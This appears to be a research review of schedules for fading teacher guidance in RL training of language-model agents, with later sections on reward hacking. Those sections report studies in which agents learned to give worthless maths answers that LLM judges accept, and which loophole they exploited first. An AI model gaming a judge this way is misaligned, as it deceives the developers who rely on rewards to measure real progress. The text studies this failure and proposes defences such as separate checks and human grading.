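A teacher's probabilities can work well as a reward when the teacher resembles the agent. In *ATOD*, Tan, Zong and colleagues (2026) trained agents with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on three kinds of multi-turn tasks: household chores in a text-based simulator (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and answering questions with a search engine. The teachers were larger models from the same family, already trained on these tasks with reinforcement learning.

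ATOD changes the weights on both signals:

token advantage = κ × teacher's guidance + ρ × outcome advantage

Over the first 80 of 150 training steps, κ falls linearly from 1 to 0.1 while ρ rises from 1 to 2. The ratio of κ to ρ therefore goes from 1:1 to 1:20, and both weights then stay fixed. Tan and colleagues keep a small weight on the teacher to stop the agent from drifting too far.

ATOD also changes how much the teacher's guidance counts in each turn. It measures how strongly the agent and teacher disagree (d) and how uncertain the agent is (h), and rescales both to between 0 and 1 within each attempt. It then multiplies the guidance for that turn by 1 − (1 − d)(1 − h). A routine action such as opening a fridge can get no guidance, while a turn with high disagreement or uncertainty keeps most of it.

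Averaged over the three kinds of task, the agents succeeded 70.6% to 71.6% of the time, compared with about 69% for their teachers. Agents trained only to match the teacher reached 64.9% to 68.1%. With the task reward alone, the smallest agent reached 33.2% and the largest reached 68.9%, so the teacher helped the largest agent much less.

To test the schedule, Tan and colleagues fixed both weights and repeated the household and shopping tasks. Average success fell from 83.9% to 74.1%. Almost two-thirds of this drop came from the smallest agent's shopping results, which fell from 86.7% to 49.2%. The other five combinations of agent and task fell by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Because the schedule both raises ρ and lowers κ, the test can't show which change mattered more.

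The largest agent's shopping results hint that keeping the teacher can hurt performance. This agent succeeded 82.0% of the time when trained with the task reward alone and 78.9% when trained with ATOD, while its teacher succeeded 75.8% of the time. The remaining teacher weight may have limited the ATOD agent, although the stronger guidance earlier in training could also have done so. A run in which κ fell to zero would help to separate these two explanations.

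### Imitating correct solutions first

The annealed part of *SG-OPD* (2026) is also imitation, but of whole solutions. For one in eight problems, the teacher writes a solution, and a program discards it if the final answer is wrong. The agent learns to reproduce the solutions that remain. This gives a weak agent examples of good work while most of its own attempts fail.

The imitation loss has its full weight until training step 30, falls to zero along a cosine curve by step 35, and stays there for the rest of the 100 steps. On four sets of competition maths problems, agents with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 27.55% accuracy with ordinary on-policy distillation, 28.59% with the annealed imitation added, and 29.53% with the full system.

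The remaining gain came from a second mechanism, which stays on throughout training. It compares the teacher's guidance for each token with the result of the answer check. If both would push the token's probability in the same direction, the system amplifies the teacher's guidance. Otherwise, the guidance keeps its normal strength.

When the imitation stage lasted until step 50 and then faded out by step 70, accuracy was 28.15% without the second mechanism. This is 0.44 points below the result for the shorter stage, but each result comes from one training run, and runs that differed only in minor settings varied by up to 0.5 points. The experiments therefore give little evidence about when to end the imitation stage. Filtering out wrong solutions mattered more. Without the filter, accuracy fell to about the level of ordinary distillation.

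In SG-OPD, the agent still learns from the teacher after step 35, because annealing removes just one form of the teacher's influence. The answer check determines only which of the teacher's solutions to keep and how strongly each token's guidance counts, so training does not end with the task reward as the agent's learning signal.

### Hints that fade as the agent improves

The other three methods reduce their weights after a fixed number of steps, whereas *Teach to Learn* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how many problems the agent still fails. Its method, HATCH, gives extra help with any problem that the agent gets wrong in all eight attempts. The agent itself, rather than a separate advisor, receives the reference solution and writes four hints based on it. It then makes eight new attempts with each hint. Some of these attempts usually succeed, so GRPO again has differences in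 reward to learn from.

During testing, however, the agent gets no hints. If attempts with hints dominate training, it may become better at using hints without becoming much better at solving problems alone. HATCH therefore multiplies the advantages from hinted attempts by a weight β:

u = unsolved / (unsolved + partly solved)

β = κ × u^γ, limited to between 0 and 1

"Unsolved" is the share of problems on which all eight attempts without hints fail, and "partly solved" is the share on which some succeed. HATCH smooths both shares over time. It worked best with γ at 5, which makes the weight fall steeply. With κ at 1, β is 0.33 when u is 0.8 but only 0.03 when u is 0.5.

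They trained an 8-billion-parameter model and tested it without hints on nine maths benchmarks:

| Weight on hinted attempts | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No hints (GRPO alone) | 47.58% |
| Fixed | 44.96% |
| Linear decrease | 48.25% |
| Exponential decrease in stages | 51.25% |
| Based on unsolved problems | 53.76% |

Hints with a fixed weight gave worse results than no hints. Decreasing the weight linearly gave slightly better results than no hints, and the adaptive rule added 6.2 points over GRPO alone. HATCH uses more computation than GRPO, with 32 extra attempts for each unsolved problem, so part of this gain may come from the additional practice. Additional practice is less likely to explain the differences between the schedules, because they all use hinted attempts.

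Like other weights that depend on performance, this one would stay high if the hints didn't help. But in these runs, the share of unsolved problems fell faster than with GRPO alone.

The four designs differ in how the guidance reaches the agent and in what lowers its weight. The last column gives average accuracy or success on the benchmarks.

| Design | Annealed guidance | What lowers the weight | Final weight | Measured effect |
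|---|---|---|---|---|
| TGPO (Liu and colleagues) | Imitation of the teacher's next token | Training step | 0 from step 200 of 300 | 45.6%, against 44.1% with a constant weight |
| ATOD (Tan and colleagues) | Reward from the teacher's probabilities | Training step | 0.1 from step 80 of 150 | 83.9%, against 74.1% with fixed weights |
| *SG-OPD* | Imitation of correct solutions | Training step | 0 after step 35 of 100 | 28.6%, against 27.6% without the solutions |
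| HATCH (*Teach to Learn*) | Hints | Fewer unsolved problems | Depends on progress | 53.8%, against 45.0% with a fixed weight |

Only ATOD anneals a reward from a second model, and it does not lower that reward's weight to zero. The evidence for removing an advisor reward completely from a language model's training is therefore indirect.

### Agents that learn to satisfy the judge

Using a judge risks reward hacking, because an agent can find wrong answers that the judge accepts. Researchers can measure this by training an agent on a judge's verdicts while a separate program that doesn't affect the reward checks whether the answers are correct.

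In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter agent on maths problems with seven judges. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the agent on a mixture of correct solutions and 14 kinds of worthless answer that language-model judges sometimes accept. They counted a judge as exploited when the share of answers that were wrong but accepted had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

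Agents exploited the judge in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems and in none of 12 runs on easy problems. They also did not exploit it in three control runs on hard problems, where the fine-tuning included no worthless answers. The original agent had produced such answers only 19 times in 174,760 responses. The experiment therefore shows what happens once an agent already has a habit of giving worthless answers, but not how often agents develop that habit unaided.

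In six further runs, the agents exploited the judge every time, even though the worthless answers made up only 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples.

Lyu and colleagues could predict which kind of answer an agent would exploit first by multiplying how often the agent wrote it by how often the judge accepted it. Suppose the agent writes 256 responses per training step. A worthless kind of answer that appears in 2% of responses and passes 60% of the time earns about 3.1 rewards per step. One that appears in 1% of responses and passes 90% of the time earns only 2.3, even though the judge is worse at catching it. In all 12 main runs with exploitation, the kind with the highest product was exploited first, while the kind the judge accepted most often was exploited first in only six.

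A judge's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of whether agents would exploit it. On hard problems, agents exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, and one with 93.3% accuracy in one of three. When the researchers repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one kind of worthless answer, the agents switched to a different kind each time. Agents never exploited one judge, which accepted each of the 14 kinds of worthless answer on at most 0.4% of problems.

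An imperfect judge does not always cause harm, however. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) found that the language-model judge they tested did no harm, although a rule-based score did. They trained models with 4 billion parameters to explain why a security program had allowed or blocked a request, and they could score each explanation exactly because they could calculate the true reasons for every decision. When they trained models on one rule-based substitute for this exact score, the substitute score was 0.940 at the end of training, but the exact score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Models trained on the exact score reached an average of 0.871.

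In later runs with other models and settings, the rule-based substitute always led to lower true scores than the exact reward, by varying amounts. Arunkumar and colleagues found that they could predict the type of failure by testing each scoring method on prepared explanations before training. The harmful substitute preferred the worse of two explanations 21% of the time, and when it erred, it tended to score explanations too high.

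### What a separate check makes possible

In both studies, the judge or its substitute supplied the whole reward. For Lyu and colleagues' maths problems, a developer could add the exact check as the task reward and lower the judge's weight. Suppose the check gives 1 for a correct answer and the judge adds β for any answer it accepts. A worthless answer that the judge accepts 60% of the time would earn 0.6β on average. The original agent solved the hard problems 16.6% of the time. If the judge accepts only the correct attempts, trying to solve a problem earns 0.166 × (1 + β) on average, so the worthless answer earns more when β is above about 0.38.

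On the easy problems, which the agent solved 76.1% of the time, the worthless answer doesn't earn more at any weight. GRPO widens the difference between hard and easy problems. An accepted answer gets an advantage of about 2.5 when the other seven attempts fail, but about 0.5 when five of them also pass. An agent is therefore most likely to exploit a judge on problems it can't yet solve, which are also the problems where developers most want extra guidance.

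The check must cover everything the developer cares about. Arunkumar and colleagues also trained agents with a reward that checked only whether they stated the right decision, not their reasons. The agents already stated it correctly almost every time, so all the rewards in a group were usually equal, and the agents learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps. The accuracy of their explanations ended at 0.714, slightly below where it started. If a developer faded out a judge of explanations and left only this check, the reward would no longer encourage the agent to keep its explanations accurate.

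### When the judge is the only measure

When a task has no check separate from the judge, as with many essays, the judge's score defines the goal, just as the reward model's score does in RLHF, so there is no other reward to anneal towards.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that TGPO mainly suits tasks with a reliable automatic check. They suggest extending it to other tasks by using stronger reward models or judges. The teacher could still fade out, but the agent would finish training on the judge's scores, including the mistaken ones. Arunkumar and colleagues point out that without a measure of the true objective, researchers cannot tell whether a rising reward reflects real improvement or reward hacking.

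One remedy is to use a better judge. Lyu and colleagues' results suggest choosing it by how often it accepts the bad answers that the agent produces, rather than by its average accuracy. The developer would need to repeat this test during training because the agent's answers change. In three of the six runs with few worthless examples, a second kind of worthless answer became dominant after the first, and measurements made before training did not predict this.

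The other remedy is evidence that does not depend on the judge, such as human grading of a small sample. Lyu and colleagues tested their exact checker this way. They graded 200 responses by hand without seeing the checker's verdicts, and agreed with it on 195. A sample of 200 is far too small to train on, and its margin of error can reach seven percentage points either way. But it would be enough to reveal a judge that accepts 90% of an agent's answers when people accept only half.
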